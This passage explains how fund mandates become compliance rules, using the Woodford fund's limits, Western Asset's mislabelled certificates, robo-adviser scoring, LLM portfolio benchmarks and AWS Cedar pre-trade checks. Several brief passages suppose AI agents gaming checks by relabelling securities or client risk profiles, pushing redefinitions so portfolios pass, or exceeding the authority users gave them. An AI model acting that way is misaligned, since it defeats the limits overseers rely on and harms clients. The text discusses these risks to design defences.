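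The fund could hold at most 10% of its value in unquoted securities, meaning those not listed on an eligible market. Woodford's firm also barred the fund from buying into new unquoted companies once these holdings reached 8.5%, and from buying any more unquoted securities at 9.5%. By the end of November 2017 these holdings had reached 9.82%, and the firm had already suspended purchases.

But the firm had promised more money to several of the companies, and told them it could pay only if the shares the fund held became listed. Between December 2017 and March 2019, four of them (Sabina, Ombu, Industrial Heat and Benevolent) listed shares on the International Stock Exchange in Guernsey. Link and Woodford's firm then stopped counting those shares toward the 10% limit.

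The shares were as hard to sell as before. Up to June 2019 the exchange recorded one trade across the four companies, in which the fund bought Sabina shares from another fund that Woodford's firm managed. Link continued to estimate the shares' value because they had no market price. Yet the listings allowed the fund to put another £65 million into Sabina and Ombu. It put a further £18 million into Proton Partners, which listed on a different small exchange. Holdings that Link valued by estimate grew from 8.8% of the fund in May 2017 to 21.5% two years later, even though the limit on unquoted securities was 10% throughout.

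The FCA's notice defines unquoted securities as those "not listed and traded on an eligible market". Software that checked only for a listing would have applied half of that definition. The four companies' shares arguably remained unquoted if "traded" means that people actually buy and sell them, but they stopped being unquoted if it means only that the exchange permits trading.

### A liquidity limit that moved by ten points in a day

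Woodford's fund also had limits on how long its holdings would take to sell. To estimate this, a firm divides the number of shares it holds by the number it could sell each day without moving the price much. That daily number depends on the participation rate, which is the fraction of a day's trading that the fund could account for.

The result varies greatly with the assumptions. Suppose a fund owns 1 million shares of a company, and 50,000 change hands on a normal day. At a participation rate of 20%, the fund sells 10,000 shares a day and needs 100 days to sell them all. If the firm splits the holding by date of sale, 30% of it counts as saleable within 30 days. At a participation rate of 100%, the fund finishes in 20 days, so the whole holding counts. If the firm instead classifies each holding by the day on which it sells the last share, none of a holding that takes 31 days to sell counts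 as saleable within 30 days.

Woodford's firm and Link used several combinations of these assumptions in 2018.

| Measure | Participation rate | How it counts a holding | Limit | Result in autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-day measure, dropped in September | 20% | Split by date of sale | At least 20% of the fund saleable in 20 days | Less than a point above the limit |
| Four-bucket model, replaced on October 15 | 100% | Whole, by date of last sale | At most 70% of the fund taking more than 30 days | 75.64%, a breach |
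| Revised four-bucket model | 100% | Whole, by date of last sale | At most 70% of the fund taking more than 30 days | 65.64%, within the limit |

The revised model differed from the old one only in its trading data. The old model used trading volumes from March 2017 on each share's main exchange, while the new one used a 12-month average from all exchanges. The fund went from breach to compliance on the day of the switch, although its holdings had not changed.

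The new data were not obviously worse, since the March 2017 volumes they replaced were a year and a half old and a fund can sell on more than one exchange. Woodford also reasonably complained about classifying a holding by the day its sale would finish. The FCA objects that the 100% participation rate more than made up for that strictness, and that he challenged the measures only when they restricted his strategy. Link had meanwhile asked for a "considerably more liquid profile". In March 2019, with the fund at 69.33%, Woodford wrote to his risk and compliance staff asking "why we can't challenge this madness". Link refused to replace the model a second time.

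Investors kept leaving the fund, and it paid them mainly by selling what was easy to sell. In the year to July 2018, 87% of the assets it sold came from holdings it could sell in full within 30 days. On May 31, 2019, Kent County Council asked to withdraw its entire £237 million, 6.5% of the fund. The FCA calculates that the fund could have sold only 8% of its assets within seven days. If it had paid Kent from that 8%, it could have sold only about 1.6% of its remaining assets within a week. Link suspended the fund on June 3 and never reopened it. Investors have since received about £2.56 billion, some £1 billion less than the fund's stated value at suspension. The FCA attributes up to £298 million of losses to unfair treatment of those still invested.

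The FCA has decided to fine Woodford £5,888,800 and his firm £40 million, and to ban him from senior roles and from managing retail funds. It had earlier secured from Link a £230 million redress scheme for investors. CMS notes that without that agreement, the FCA would have proposed a £50 million penalty for Link.

Woodford and his firm have taken their cases to the Upper Tribunal, which will consider the evidence afresh. In *Woodford Investment Management*, the law firm Irwin Mitchell expected a hearing "most probably in 2026". No ruling appears to have followed by early December, so the findings remain provisional. Woodford strongly disagrees with them and predicted that the tribunal would "shed much-needed light" on the FCA's own conduct, according to Not Ltd's *Neil Woodford fined £46m and banned from senior City roles*. He told the regulator in interviews that he was entitled to rely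 on Link and his own risk staff to set suitable limits.

A second dispute, which does not concern the failed fund, began in June 2026, when the FCA opened civil proceedings against Woodford and his new platform, W4.0, for "operating without authorisation" (Investment Week, *Neil Woodford and W4.0 to face FCA civil case*, 2026). The firm rejects that description (Grice, *'We do not accept the FCA's characterisation'*, 2026).

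### What an encoding would need

A manager is supposed to respond to a limit by trading, but the measured share can also fall without a trade. This can happen because someone redefines the category, as YieldPlus's trustees did, because a fact about the holding changes, as when Sabina listed its shares, or because the measurement method changes, as with the revised liquidity model. A compliance engine that stores only a threshold and a current label for each security would have treated all three changes as compliant.

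It is better to control who may change the mandate's definitions than to freeze them permanently. The mandate would name an industry scheme and its date, and changing the scheme would take the same approval as changing the percentage. A company that sells its arms business should leave the arms category, and a company whose shares start trading heavily should leave the unquoted one. A permanent freeze would wrongly block purchases in both cases.

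That control depends on a record of changes. Each time someone edits a label, a definition or a formula, the software can recalculate every limit before and after the edit, using the same holdings and prices. If a breach disappears, someone other than the manager must approve the change before it takes effect. On October 15, 2018, this comparison would have shown a drop of ten percentage points without any trades. But Link knew about that change and had agreed to it, so the comparison would have helped only if it had gone to someone more independent, such as the regulator or the fund's investors. A record of changes also doesn't reveal a label that was wrong from the start, which was the problem at Western Asset.

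Look-through means testing what a security depends on instead of its legal form. Each pool of mortgages usually has its own legal issuer, so twenty pools at 5% each pass an issuer cap just as the twenty banks do. Looking through to the borrowers would show that all twenty pools depend on the same housing market. YieldPlus's original policy already did this for other asset-backed securities by putting those that drew on a similar source of revenue in the same industry.

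A test of how long the Guernsey shares would take to sell would have been more useful than any definition of "listed". Both versions of the four-bucket model kept the shares in the slowest category after they listed. But the result of a time-to-sell test changes with its inputs, so the mandate must fix the participation rate, the period and source of the trading data, and how to count a partly saleable holding. It should also require the result to be compared with likely withdrawals. The FCA criticised the firm's stress tests because they did not allow for other investors following a large investor out of the fund.

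### What an optimizer does at the edge of a rule

An optimizer is a program that searches for the portfolio with the best score, such as the highest expected return, within a set of constraints. If a limit rules out a better score, the solution usually lies on that limit. Suppose private mortgage securities yield 6%, corporate bonds yield 5.5%, and the program maximises only yield. With a 25% industry cap, it puts as close to 25% as it can into mortgage securities. If someone reclassifies them as belonging to no industry, the cap no longer applies and the program goes to 100%, or to the next limit, whereas YieldPlus's human managers went only to about 50%.

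The temptation can be strong. On the same figures, moving 25% of a $13.5 billion fund from corporate bonds to mortgage securities would earn an extra $17 million a year. Mathematicians call the gain from loosening a constraint by one unit its shadow price, and most optimizers output it. Trustees could use it to find the definitions that a manager has most reason to contest.

An ordinary optimizer takes asset categories as given, so it cannot reclassify anything, but it tends to select assets that have been misclassified. Riskier assets usually offer higher returns, so a program that ranks assets by return within each category will favour those whose label understates their risk. If someone marks an untraded share as liquid, the program may buy as much of it as the other limits allow.

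An AI agent with access to email and databases could also suggest that a company list its shares, propose a different average for trading volumes, or switch to a data supplier whose industry classification lets the portfolio pass. It could do any of this without intending to cheat. Woodford's firm openly suggested the Guernsey listings and argued for the new volume data, and Woodford seems to have believed that the liquidity model was wrong. At a board meeting in March 2019, one of the firm's directors acknowledged that "that strategy pushes us close to all of our limits".

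An agent that trades should therefore have no power to edit labels, choose data suppliers or select the liquidity model. It still needs a way to object, because it may be right that a measure is flawed. A member of Woodford's risk team advised him to save his challenge for a time when the fund was within its limits. Software can enforce that advice by accepting proposals at any time but applying a looser measure only after the fund has met the old one for, say, three months. Requiring the portfolio to pass under two independent industry classification schemes would also help, because one scheme may correctly classify an asset that the other misclassifies.

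In the example mandate, the trustees could replace "no undue concentration in any industry" with a 20% cap on each industry under two named schemes. They could rewrite clause 4 so that the manager must be able to sell at least 30% of the fund within 20 business days, at a participation rate of 20%, counting only trades between unrelated parties over the past six months. They should still keep a sentence requiring enough liquidity for the withdrawals they expect. The FCA's central criticism of Woodford is that he treated the numerical limits as his whole duty, and an agent given only the coded limits would do the same.

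## A wrong label in the compliance system: Western Asset

Clause 5 of the example mandate, "The manager shall buy nothing closed to pension plans", depends on a record of which securities are closed, although it has no threshold to dispute or measurement method to choose. Western Asset, a Californian bond manager, kept such a record. In February 2007 a compliance officer had one entry in it changed, and 99 pension accounts ended up with about $90 million of a security that their owners were not allowed to buy.

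### A security with two plausible labels

The security came from The Hartford, an American insurer that was arranging a standby source of cash. Under its *Put Option Agreement* (2007), The Hartford paid a premium for the right to sell up to about $500 million of its own notes to a trust named Glen Meadow, which had to buy them. In the meantime, the trust held other assets and swap contracts with Merrill Lynch. Investors bought certificates in a linked "pass-through" trust.

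The certificates looked like asset-backed securities because they were backed by a trust holding a pool of assets. They also looked like corporate debt because the trust could end up holding The Hartford's notes. Whichever label applied, the offering documents barred employee benefit plans subject to the pension law ERISA from buying them. The Hartford could impose this condition because the certificates were sold in a private placement, which is a sale to selected investors instead of the public.

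### How one edit opened the security to pension plans

JD Supra's *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser Over Alleged Failure*, in which the law firm Goodwin summarises the SEC's orders, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Western Asset ran each purchase through a pre-trade check before dividing it among its clients. To describe a new security in the compliance system, staff relied on data providers such as Bloomberg and on the firm's own trading desk. They did not "independently review any offering documents", although the firm had received those for Glen Meadow.

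Staff first entered the certificates as an asset-backed security that was not eligible for ERISA clients. On January 31, 2007, the firm made its first purchase, of $50 million. The next day a compliance officer followed up an exception report from the overnight compliance run and had the security type changed to "corporate debt". The new type agreed with the market data. But the system also used the type to decide eligibility, in effect as follows:

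- asset-backed security: closed to ERISA accounts
- corporate debt: open to ERISA accounts

The edit therefore made the certificates available to every ERISA client at once. Western Asset eventually bought $204 million of them for 233 accounts, including the 99 pension accounts.

Every later check passed because it used the same entry. The pre-trade check found the certificates listed as eligible for ERISA accounts and allowed the allocation. The overnight run made the same comparison and got the same result. If it ran every business night, it passed the holdings more than 400 times before anyone noticed the mistake. The repeated passes added no evidence that the certificates were eligible, because none of the checks went back to the offering documents.

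### Coding error or override

The two agencies that investigated describe the edit differently. The SEC (2014) calls it a "coding error". According to the US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M*, Western Asset's compliance system "recognized" that the terms of the securities barred ERISA accounts, and the firm "overrode the system".

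The accounts differ on what the original entry meant. If "not eligible" was the default for asset-backed securities, it was correct only by luck, because it wasn't based on Glen Meadow's terms. If somebody entered it because of those terms, the edit removed a correct restriction. The finding that staff did not review the offering documents supports the first explanation.

However, the dates partly support the Labor Department. It says the prohibited purchases began on January 31, a day before the edit, when the entry should still have blocked them. If pension accounts received certificates that day, somebody got them past a working check. But Western Asset may have placed the order on January 31 and divided the certificates among its clients later.

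Neither agency alleges that the officer meant to let pension plans in, and the SEC found the purchases negligent. The edit still had the effect of an override, because it turned a refusal into a permission. An override log that recorded only what staff declared to be overrides would have missed this edit, which would have appeared in the firm's records as a routine data correction.

### Discovery and a 22-month delay

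On October 7, 2008, a former client told Western Asset that the certificates were not appropriate for ERISA accounts. The firm marked them as ineligible again and began an investigation. In December its compliance committee concluded that the firm had broken neither ERISA nor any client's guidelines, though it might be liable to the issuer for breaching the terms of the offering.

This conclusion had some logic, because the ban was in The Hartford's documents and a client's mandate did not necessarily repeat it. NYU Law's *Western Asset Management Company* quotes the SEC's description of the ban as "an issuer-imposed restriction". But the firm had checked its clients' guidelines by keyword search, and the SEC found that the search missed relevant guidelines for two accounts of one client, as well as an unrelated breach for another. Keyword searches are weak at this task. A search for "ERISA"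 would miss clause 5 of the example mandate, which refers to pension plans without naming the law.

Western Asset had told clients in writing that it would correct any "breach or error" immediately and reimburse net losses. According to JD Supra, the committee also never discussed whether putting the certificates in the wrong accounts was an error under that policy. The SEC criticised the firm's "narrow definition" of "error". The firm had a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because under the policy clients kept any gain from an error while the firm paid for any loss, and the certificates had already lost much of their value.

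The firm considered selling in February and March 2009 but held on because the price had fallen further. By waiting for a recovery, it risked further losses for clients who didn't know about the mistake. It sold everything in May and June for far less than its clients had paid. It told most of them about the mistake in August 2010, 22 months after learning of it.

Western Asset settled with both agencies on January 27, 2014, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total of just over $21 million covers two matters. For Glen Meadow, the firm paid a little over $10 million to clients and a $1 million penalty to each agency. The other $9 million or so was for cross-trading. The firm sold mortgage securities from some clients' accounts to dealers and arranged for other clients to buy them from those dealers at prices that favoured the buyers. Some of the sellers had to sell because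 downgrades had made the securities ineligible under their guidelines, so mandates applied as written also contributed to that case.

### Later cases of missing or incomplete data

The rule at Western Asset and the software's logic were both correct. The result was wrong because of the false entry, and the software gave no warning because no data was missing. In several later cases, by contrast, firms lacked data and acted as if they had it.

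Vanguard's Australian business ran a bond fund of about A$1 billion that tracked an index. Vanguard claimed that the index excluded companies with significant business in fossil fuels and certain other industries. Professional Planner's *Vanguard fined $12.9m for poor screening of ESG fund* (2024) reports the judge's finding that about 74% of the fund by market value had not been researched or screened against the relevant criteria. An exclusion list contains only companies that somebody has researched and rejected, so a company that nobody has researched passes. Vanguard admitted the gap, according to the Australian regulator ASIC, and the court fined it A$12.9 million.

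The American fund manager WisdomTree promised to exclude companies with "any involvement" in fossil fuels or tobacco. According to the SEC's order, the data it bought from one vendor identified only some of the fossil-fuel companies, and WisdomTree did not buy the supplement that would have identified more. It added a second vendor, but its own reports showed from at least September 2020 that some fossil-fuel companies were still not being excluded. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Charges WisdomTree with ESG Investment Criteria Failures* (2024) reports that the firm agreed to a $4 million penalty.

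First Western, an adviser in Colorado, dealt with a restriction much like Glen Meadow's. Under the SEC's Rule 144A, issuers can sell unregistered securities to institutions that invest at least $100 million. Winston & Strawn's *By Enforcement, SEC Clarifies Prohibition on Re-Distribution of 144A Securities* (2020) reports that First Western bought over $666 million of these securities between 2010 and 2017 for 81 accounts that did not qualify, held by individuals, trusts and small institutions. The firm paid $200,000. It had no procedure for such securities, so its failure did not come from a wrong label. Encoding the restriction would require a label for the security and another for the client, and an error in either would let a forbidden purchase through.

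Western Asset paid a much larger penalty of $100 million in June 2026. However, *Western Asset agrees to $100M SEC penalty over cherry-picking scheme* (InvestmentNews, 2026) traces that case to a former investment chief's allocation of trades, not to a wrong label.

### What each remedy would have caught

The most direct remedy is to store eligibility separately from security type and to attach its source. For Glen Meadow, the entry would read "closed to ERISA plans" and link to the sentence in the offering documents, with the date and the reader's name. Changing the security type would then not affect eligibility, so the edit of February 1 would have done no harm. Somebody must read the documents, but that is a modest amount of work for a $50 million purchase. A language model can search a long offering document for restrictions on buyers, and if it returns the exact passage, a person can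 confirm it in a minute. This remedy would have helped WisdomTree less, because no single document establishes that a company is not involved in fossil fuels.

A label with no source should count as "unknown", and the engine should block purchases of anything unknown until someone has checked it. This policy would have stopped most of the Vanguard fund's purchases, which would have shown Vanguard before it sold the fund that nobody had screened most of the index. The policy also blocks many harmless securities, and a firm that can't afford to research them all should promise its clients less.

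A second reader catches mistakes in reading, provided the two work independently. Suppose a database covers 10,000 securities and a reader gets the eligibility of one in 200 wrong, leaving 50 wrong labels. If a second, independent reader has the same error rate, both will be wrong on only 0.25 securities on average (10,000 × 1/200 × 1/200). If both copy their answers from the same vendor, all 50 errors remain. A second data feed would probably not have caught the error at Western Asset, because market data providers described the certificates as a corporate security, so the second reader needed to open the offering documents.

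Two language models that read the same document are also less independent than two people with different training, because both models may misread the same ambiguous sentence. Firms can measure this by giving both models documents with known answers and counting how often the models make the same mistake.

Logging overrides helps if the software identifies them by their effect, using the same before-and-after comparison that would have exposed Woodford's new liquidity model. On February 1, 2007, the comparison would have shown that changing the security type would make a private placement available to every ERISA client, and a second person would have had to approve the edit. An approver who trusted the market data might still have agreed, so this remedy works best when the approver must also look at the source document.

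The same control matters when an AI agent handles exception reports, which firms have good reason to automate because the work is repetitive. Relabelling the security is often the quickest way to clear an exception, so an agent judged by how many exceptions it closes may learn to relabel securities that were labelled correctly.

Re-testing holdings catches a wrong label only if the labels are checked too. Western Asset already ran an overnight check, but comparing labels with the source documents would have taken far more work, so a firm might do it for a sample. If staff had re-read the documents for a random tenth of the firm's private placements each quarter, they would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding the mistake in the six full quarters before the former client reported it. If they had re-read the documents for every private placement once a year, they would have found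 it by early 2008.

None of these remedies would have made Western Asset tell its clients. When staff restored the correct label in October 2008, the software could have listed every pension account that held the certificates. A mandate can require the manager to send that list to the affected clients automatically. In the example mandate, the trustees could extend clause 5: "If the fund holds anything that was closed to pension plans when the manager bought it, for whatever reason, the manager shall tell the trustees within five business days and reimburse any net loss." The words "for whatever reason" prevent an argument over what counts as an error. The trustees, not the manager who has to pay for the loss, should then decide whether to sell at once or wait for a better price.

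## Suitability: how questionnaires turn a client into a risk score

Firms that manage money for individuals label their clients as well as securities, using words such as "conservative" or "balanced", and choose investments to match. An investment is suitable if it fits the circumstances and aims of the person who will own it. Clause 2 of the example mandate ("Investments shall suit members who will retire in about ten years") requires this fit but doesn't describe it. Robo-advisers, online services that recommend or run portfolios with little human involvement, automated judgements of suitability long before language models could give advice. They typically score a client's answers to a questionnaire and add up the points.

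### What the rules require

American brokers must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires them to consider the customer's age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. The weight of each factor can vary from case to case, but a broker who leaves one out must document why it is irrelevant. The investment must suit at least some investors, it must suit this customer, and a series of trades must not be excessive even if each trade is suitable alone. An AI agent that trades all day could easily break the last requirement.

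When a broker advises a retail customer, the SEC's stricter Regulation Best Interest applies instead of Rule 2111. The broker must act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interest first. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges more and pays the broker a commission. Both might be suitable, but the broker would struggle to show that the more expensive one is in the customer's best interest. Most American robo-advisers register as investment advisers, not brokers, so they owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a separate law.

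The EU directive MiFID II requires firms to assess suitability when they give investment advice or manage portfolios. The firm must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). In its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, lists facts that can matter, such as a new child, an insecure job or a planned house purchase. It adds that software that classifies clients "broadly" is not fit for purpose.

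The firm is responsible for the result, whether a person or a program produced it. ESMA's guidelines tell firms not to suggest that the client decides what is suitable, and a disclaimer does not reduce the firm's responsibility. Firms must also document their algorithms, test them regularly and be ready to suspend advice if they find an error.

American regulators have so far relied on existing duties to govern AI advice, so a broker that lets an agent recommend investments still needs a reasonable basis for each recommendation. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. In its annual oversight report in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that the agents' multi-step reasoning can be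 hard to audit.

### From answers to a portfolio

A typical robo-adviser asks between three and nine questions that could affect the portfolio. It gives each answer a number of points and adds them:

score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The firm divides the possible scores into bands and prepares a model portfolio for each. Each client receives the portfolio for the band their score falls in.

Ana and Ben are fictitious clients who each invest $100,000. Ana is a freelancer who will need $90,000 for a house in two years. Ben has a secure job and is saving for retirement. Their robo-adviser gives up to 10 points per question, and a total score from 26 to 35 leads to a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds.

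| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In two years: 0 | In fifteen years: 10 |
| How steady is your income? | Irregular: 2 | Very steady: 10 |
| How large a loss would you accept in a year? | 30%: 10 | 10%: 2 |
| How much investing have you done? | A lot: 10 | None: 0 |
| What is your goal? | Growth: 8 | Growth: 8 |
| **Score** | **30** | **30** |

The portfolio is too risky for both Ana and Ben. If shares fall 17% and bonds don't move, each portfolio drops to $89,800. Ana can no longer pay for the house. Ben can wait for a recovery, but the loss is more than he said he would accept, so he may panic and sell.

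Ana said on the questionnaire when she would need the money. That answer earned no points, but her experience and willingness to take risks made up for it. Adding up points always lets some answers offset others, even though experience doesn't lower the price of a house. ESMA is stricter when a couple share an account. If they can't agree whose information the firm should use, it should use the more cautious partner's, and averaging the two would probably break the rules. A risk score averages one person's conflicting needs in much the same way.

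### Which answers change the portfolio

Tertilt and Scholz found that some robo-advisers asked questions that had no effect on the risk assessment. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarises their study, which covered seven German, three American and three British services between April and June 2016. They entered different combinations of answers and recorded the resulting risk profiles and portfolios. To compare the questionnaires, they sorted the questions into 35 subcategories under general information, risk tolerance and risk capacity (the ability to bear a loss).

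Most of the questionnaires also scored too low on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to related questions agree. Ross takes this to mean that robo-advisers keep their questionnaires short to save clients' time. But we would also expect a low alpha if the questions measure different things, such as Ana's deadline and her taste for risk, which need not be related. In that case each question may be good, and the mistake is to add the answers together.

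For *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) ran a much larger test in June 2021. They point out that Tertilt and Scholz tried only some combinations of answers and examined each question without controlling for the others. They used scripts to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisers, which together held roughly three-quarters of the market, and collected about 243,000 sets of answers with the resulting portfolios. For each service, they fitted a regression that predicted the share of risky assets from the answers. They then measured how much each question mattered by shuffling its answers, one question at a time, and checking how much worse the predictions became.

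A question about attitude to risk had the most effect on the portfolio at 12 of the 16 services. Experience mattered most at three and the client's goal at one. Every service asked how much the client wanted to invest, but the amount hardly affected any portfolio. At two services, Ginmon and Solidvest, the scripts varied eight answers, and a single answer about risk explained all the variation in the portfolios.

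Fifteen of the 16 services asked about the time horizon, but the answer was among the three most influential at only eight. In the regression for Scalable Capital, the largest service in the sample, moving from the shortest horizon to the longest raised the recommended share of risky assets by only about 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 56 points for moving from the lowest acceptable volatility to the highest. A client like Ana would have received nearly the same portfolio with a two-year deadline as with a ten-year one, unless she had chosen "preserve wealth" as her goal, which cut the share of risky assets by about 12 points.

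The services also offered little choice. Twelve of them had ten or fewer portfolios, and Solidvest assigned 5,184 sets of answers to just three. Scherer and Lehner conclude that "robo-advice comes in a tin". They think this is deliberate, because clients trust advice that matches what they already believe and regulators approve of such advice. Financial theory can lead to stranger recommendations. Even a cautious young civil servant might put all their savings into shares if 90% of their wealth is a secure future salary, which behaves much like a government bond. A firm would find that advice hard to defend in court after a crash.

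Scherer and Lehner also question the points for experience. They argue that portfolio theory gives no reason why a novice should hold fewer shares, and suspect that robo-advisers reward experience to satisfy regulators. ESMA, however, treats little experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk as a contradiction that the firm should resolve with the client. A client who doesn't understand a complex product should not own it, so both views make sense if software uses experience to decide which products are open to the client, but not to raise or lower the share of ordinary equities.

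### Is a crude score better than a varying judgement?

Defenders of scoring can point to the record of human advisers. Scherer and Lehner cite a 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues, in which differences in client characteristics such as risk aversion, wealth and time horizon explained only 12% of the variation in advice. They also cite research in which advisers ignored clients' stated preferences. At the robo-advisers, the client's answers explained about 82% of the variation on average. The wide gap between the two figures favours the robo-advisers, although they are not directly comparable because the first figure comes from real clients and the second from scripts that tested invented ones.

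The scripts also show that outsiders can audit a score. Scherer and Lehner completed one robo-adviser's questionnaire 17,000 times, changing the answers slightly each time, which nobody could do with a human adviser. Their test revealed which questions had no effect, and a regulator could use the same method to look for clients like Ana.

However, a client's score is consistent only if their answers are consistent. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, a 2026 study, tested whether the order of the listed answers affects which one people choose. In a survey of experienced American investors, the order significantly changed responses to common questions about risk tolerance. In a preregistered randomised trial with a leading Chinese robo-adviser, it also affected clients' risk assessments and their real investments. The study's conference slides report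 that reversing the order lowered the share of clients who invested at all by about 2.5 percentage points in a sample of 6,440. The same person can therefore get a different score depending on how the answers are ordered. ESMA already tells firms to avoid layouts that steer clients, but an audit of the scoring formula would not detect this effect.

Scores are also inconsistent between firms, so a "conservative" label means little unless the reader knows which firm assigned it. In Scherer and Lehner's sample, the least risky portfolio held no risky assets at one service and 30% at another. The share in the riskiest portfolio ranged from 63% to 100%.

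The defence is stronger for rules in general than for adding up points, because a firm can apply separate limits just as consistently and an auditor can test them with the same scripts. A human adviser may still notice something that no question covers, such as a client's plan to divorce. That is a reason to let clients speak to a person, but it doesn't justify adding up points.

### Limits instead of points

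To stop one answer from cancelling another, software can turn each answer into its own ceiling on shares and apply the lowest:

maximum in shares = min(limit from deadlines, limit from ability to bear losses, limit from willingness to bear losses)

The score put both Ana and Ben at 60% in shares. Suppose the firm plans for a 40% fall in shares. Ana's willingness to lose 30% would allow 75% in shares (30 ÷ 40), but she must keep her $90,000 in cash or in safe bonds that mature before she buys the house, so her ceiling is 10%. Ben's deadline and income allow far more, but his 10% loss limit gives him a ceiling of 25%.

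The lowest limit can be too cautious. With only 25% in shares, Ben may end up with too little for retirement, and he may have said 10% because he had never invested before. Ana's deadline is a hard constraint, but Ben's tolerance might change once somebody shows him what a low-risk portfolio is likely to earn over fifteen years. ESMA expects firms to explain the link between risk and return, but warns them not to coax clients into a new profile just to make a product appear suitable. It suggests checking for profiles that change too often or in the days before a recommended investment. Software can run that check on every change. The check is especially important when an AI agent both interviews clients and selects investments, because the agent could get an unsuitable trade through by changing either the client's risk label or the security's.

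Under ESMA's guidelines, a firm may also assess later decisions against the strategy in a portfolio management agreement, if the agreement defines a suitable strategy in enough detail. A person then judges suitability when the parties sign the agreement, and software checks each order against its terms. For clause 2, the trustees could agree to cap shares at 20% of the fund plus 4 percentage points for each year until the members retire. The cap would be 60% today and 20% at retirement. The trustees would need to revisit the suitability judgement if circumstances changed, for example if the employer offered early retirement to half its staff.

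### Language models as advisers

A language model can read "I need $90,000 for a house in two years" without turning it into points, and it can ask a follow-up question when two answers conflict. In principle that removes the need for a score, but the model may still guess at details the client left out.

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gives some evidence of such guessing. The researchers assigned a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking attitude to GPT, Gemini and Llama models and scored their responses for risk tolerance and time horizon. The risk scores moved in the right direction, with GPT's average rising from 11 for the risk-averse investor to 22 for the neutral one and 39 for the risk-seeking one, and the other two models gave similar results. But the time scores also changed, and in opposite directions for two of the models. Between the risk-averse and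 the risk-seeking investor, GPT's rose from 12 to 18 while Gemini's fell from 18 to 10. Nobody can tell from a client's appetite for risk when they will need their money, so an adviser built on either model should ask for the date instead of inferring it.

Building a portfolio takes much more than filling in a questionnaire. *PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested ten Chinese language models on the whole process. Each model managed a simulated portfolio under a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive profile, and could invest in 98 assets, including shares, bonds, commodities and cryptocurrencies. Each profile capped the combined holding of shares and cryptocurrencies, set a minimum for bonds and cash (40% for the conservative profile and 20% for the balanced one) and limited the drawdown, the fall from the portfolio's highest value. The models made 11 monthly decisions for 2024 and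 weekly decisions in three periods of stress: the Chinese market shock of 2015–16, the COVID crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022.

| Profile | Cap on shares and crypto | Largest drawdown allowed | 2024 portfolios within both asset limits | Models within the drawdown limit in all three stress periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40% | 10% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 10 |
| Balanced | 65% | 20% | 31 of 110 | 9 of 10 |
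| Aggressive | 90% | 35% | 83 of 110 | 10 of 10 |

Nine of the ten models never met the conservative asset limits. Yet every portfolio stayed within its drawdown limit in 2024 because markets were rising, so a client who looked only at losses would have seen nothing wrong. The extra risk became visible in the stress periods, and the worst conservative portfolio fell 17.7% in 2020.

The design of the test explains much of the failure. At each decision, a model first interpreted the market, then marked each asset as buy, hold or sell, and finally set the weights. Only the prompts for the first two steps included the client's profile. The prompt for the last step included those signals and market statistics, but not the 40% limits. A "buy" signal does not include the rule that shares must stay below 40% of the portfolio, just as a score of 30 does not include the fact that Ana is buying a house.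 The results therefore do not show that the models would ignore a limit stated in the prompt for the last step.

The profile still had some influence. For the same model and date, switching from the conservative to the aggressive profile raised the weight of shares and cryptocurrencies by an average of 17.5 percentage points, while the cap on them rose by 50 points. The models also tended to spread money widely, over an average of 73 assets. An equal split over all 98 would put 54% in shares and cryptocurrencies and 19% in bonds and cash, which breaks both limits for the conservative profile. Weak arithmetic is a less likely cause of the breaches, because eight of the ten models scored above 94% on a separate test of calculating position sizes.

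Stronger models have appeared since, but they too would need to receive the limits at the step where they set the weights. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran a conventional optimizer with the limits as explicit constraints and accepted only solutions that met them. Its portfolios kept to the profile but held only 8 to 14 securities, with as much as 72% in one. An issuer limit would have prevented that concentration, but the profiles had none. They also didn't include the date when the client needs the money, so even a portfolio that met every conservative limit might not suit Ana.

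Zhao and colleagues measured compliance after the models had chosen their portfolios, and the simulation carried out the trades even when the portfolios broke the limits. A pre-trade check could apply the same two asset limits using only the proposed weights and a label for each asset. It would have stopped 108 of the 110 conservative portfolios in 2024 before the first order, and could have reported the broken limit to the model and requested a new portfolio.

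## Writing mandate clauses in the policy languages Cedar and Dogwood

To buy shares, a language model must write a tool call, a structured request such as "buy $600,000 of company X", for other software to carry out. A pre-trade check can therefore sit between the model and the broker, and compliance staff can write the check's rules in a policy language. Amazon has developed two such languages, Cedar for rules about a single action and Dogwood for rules about a series of actions.

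### From a tool call to a decision

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs AI agents for its customers on Bedrock AgentCore. The service's policy feature left its trial phase on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Each agent sends its tool calls through a gateway, where a policy engine checks them against the customer's rules. The gateway then forwards or blocks each call.

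The engine sits outside the model because nobody can fully trust the model. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a model can invent facts or mistake text in a document for an instruction. Telling it in a prompt to follow the mandate is therefore a weak control. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust but hard to audit across many tools. A person could approve every call, but people tire of this and stop looking closely.

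The gateway turns each call into a request with four parts. The descriptions below follow AWS's AgentCore documentation, with details filled in from the example mandate.

| Part | Meaning | In the example | Where AgentCore gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The user the agent works for | Login token |
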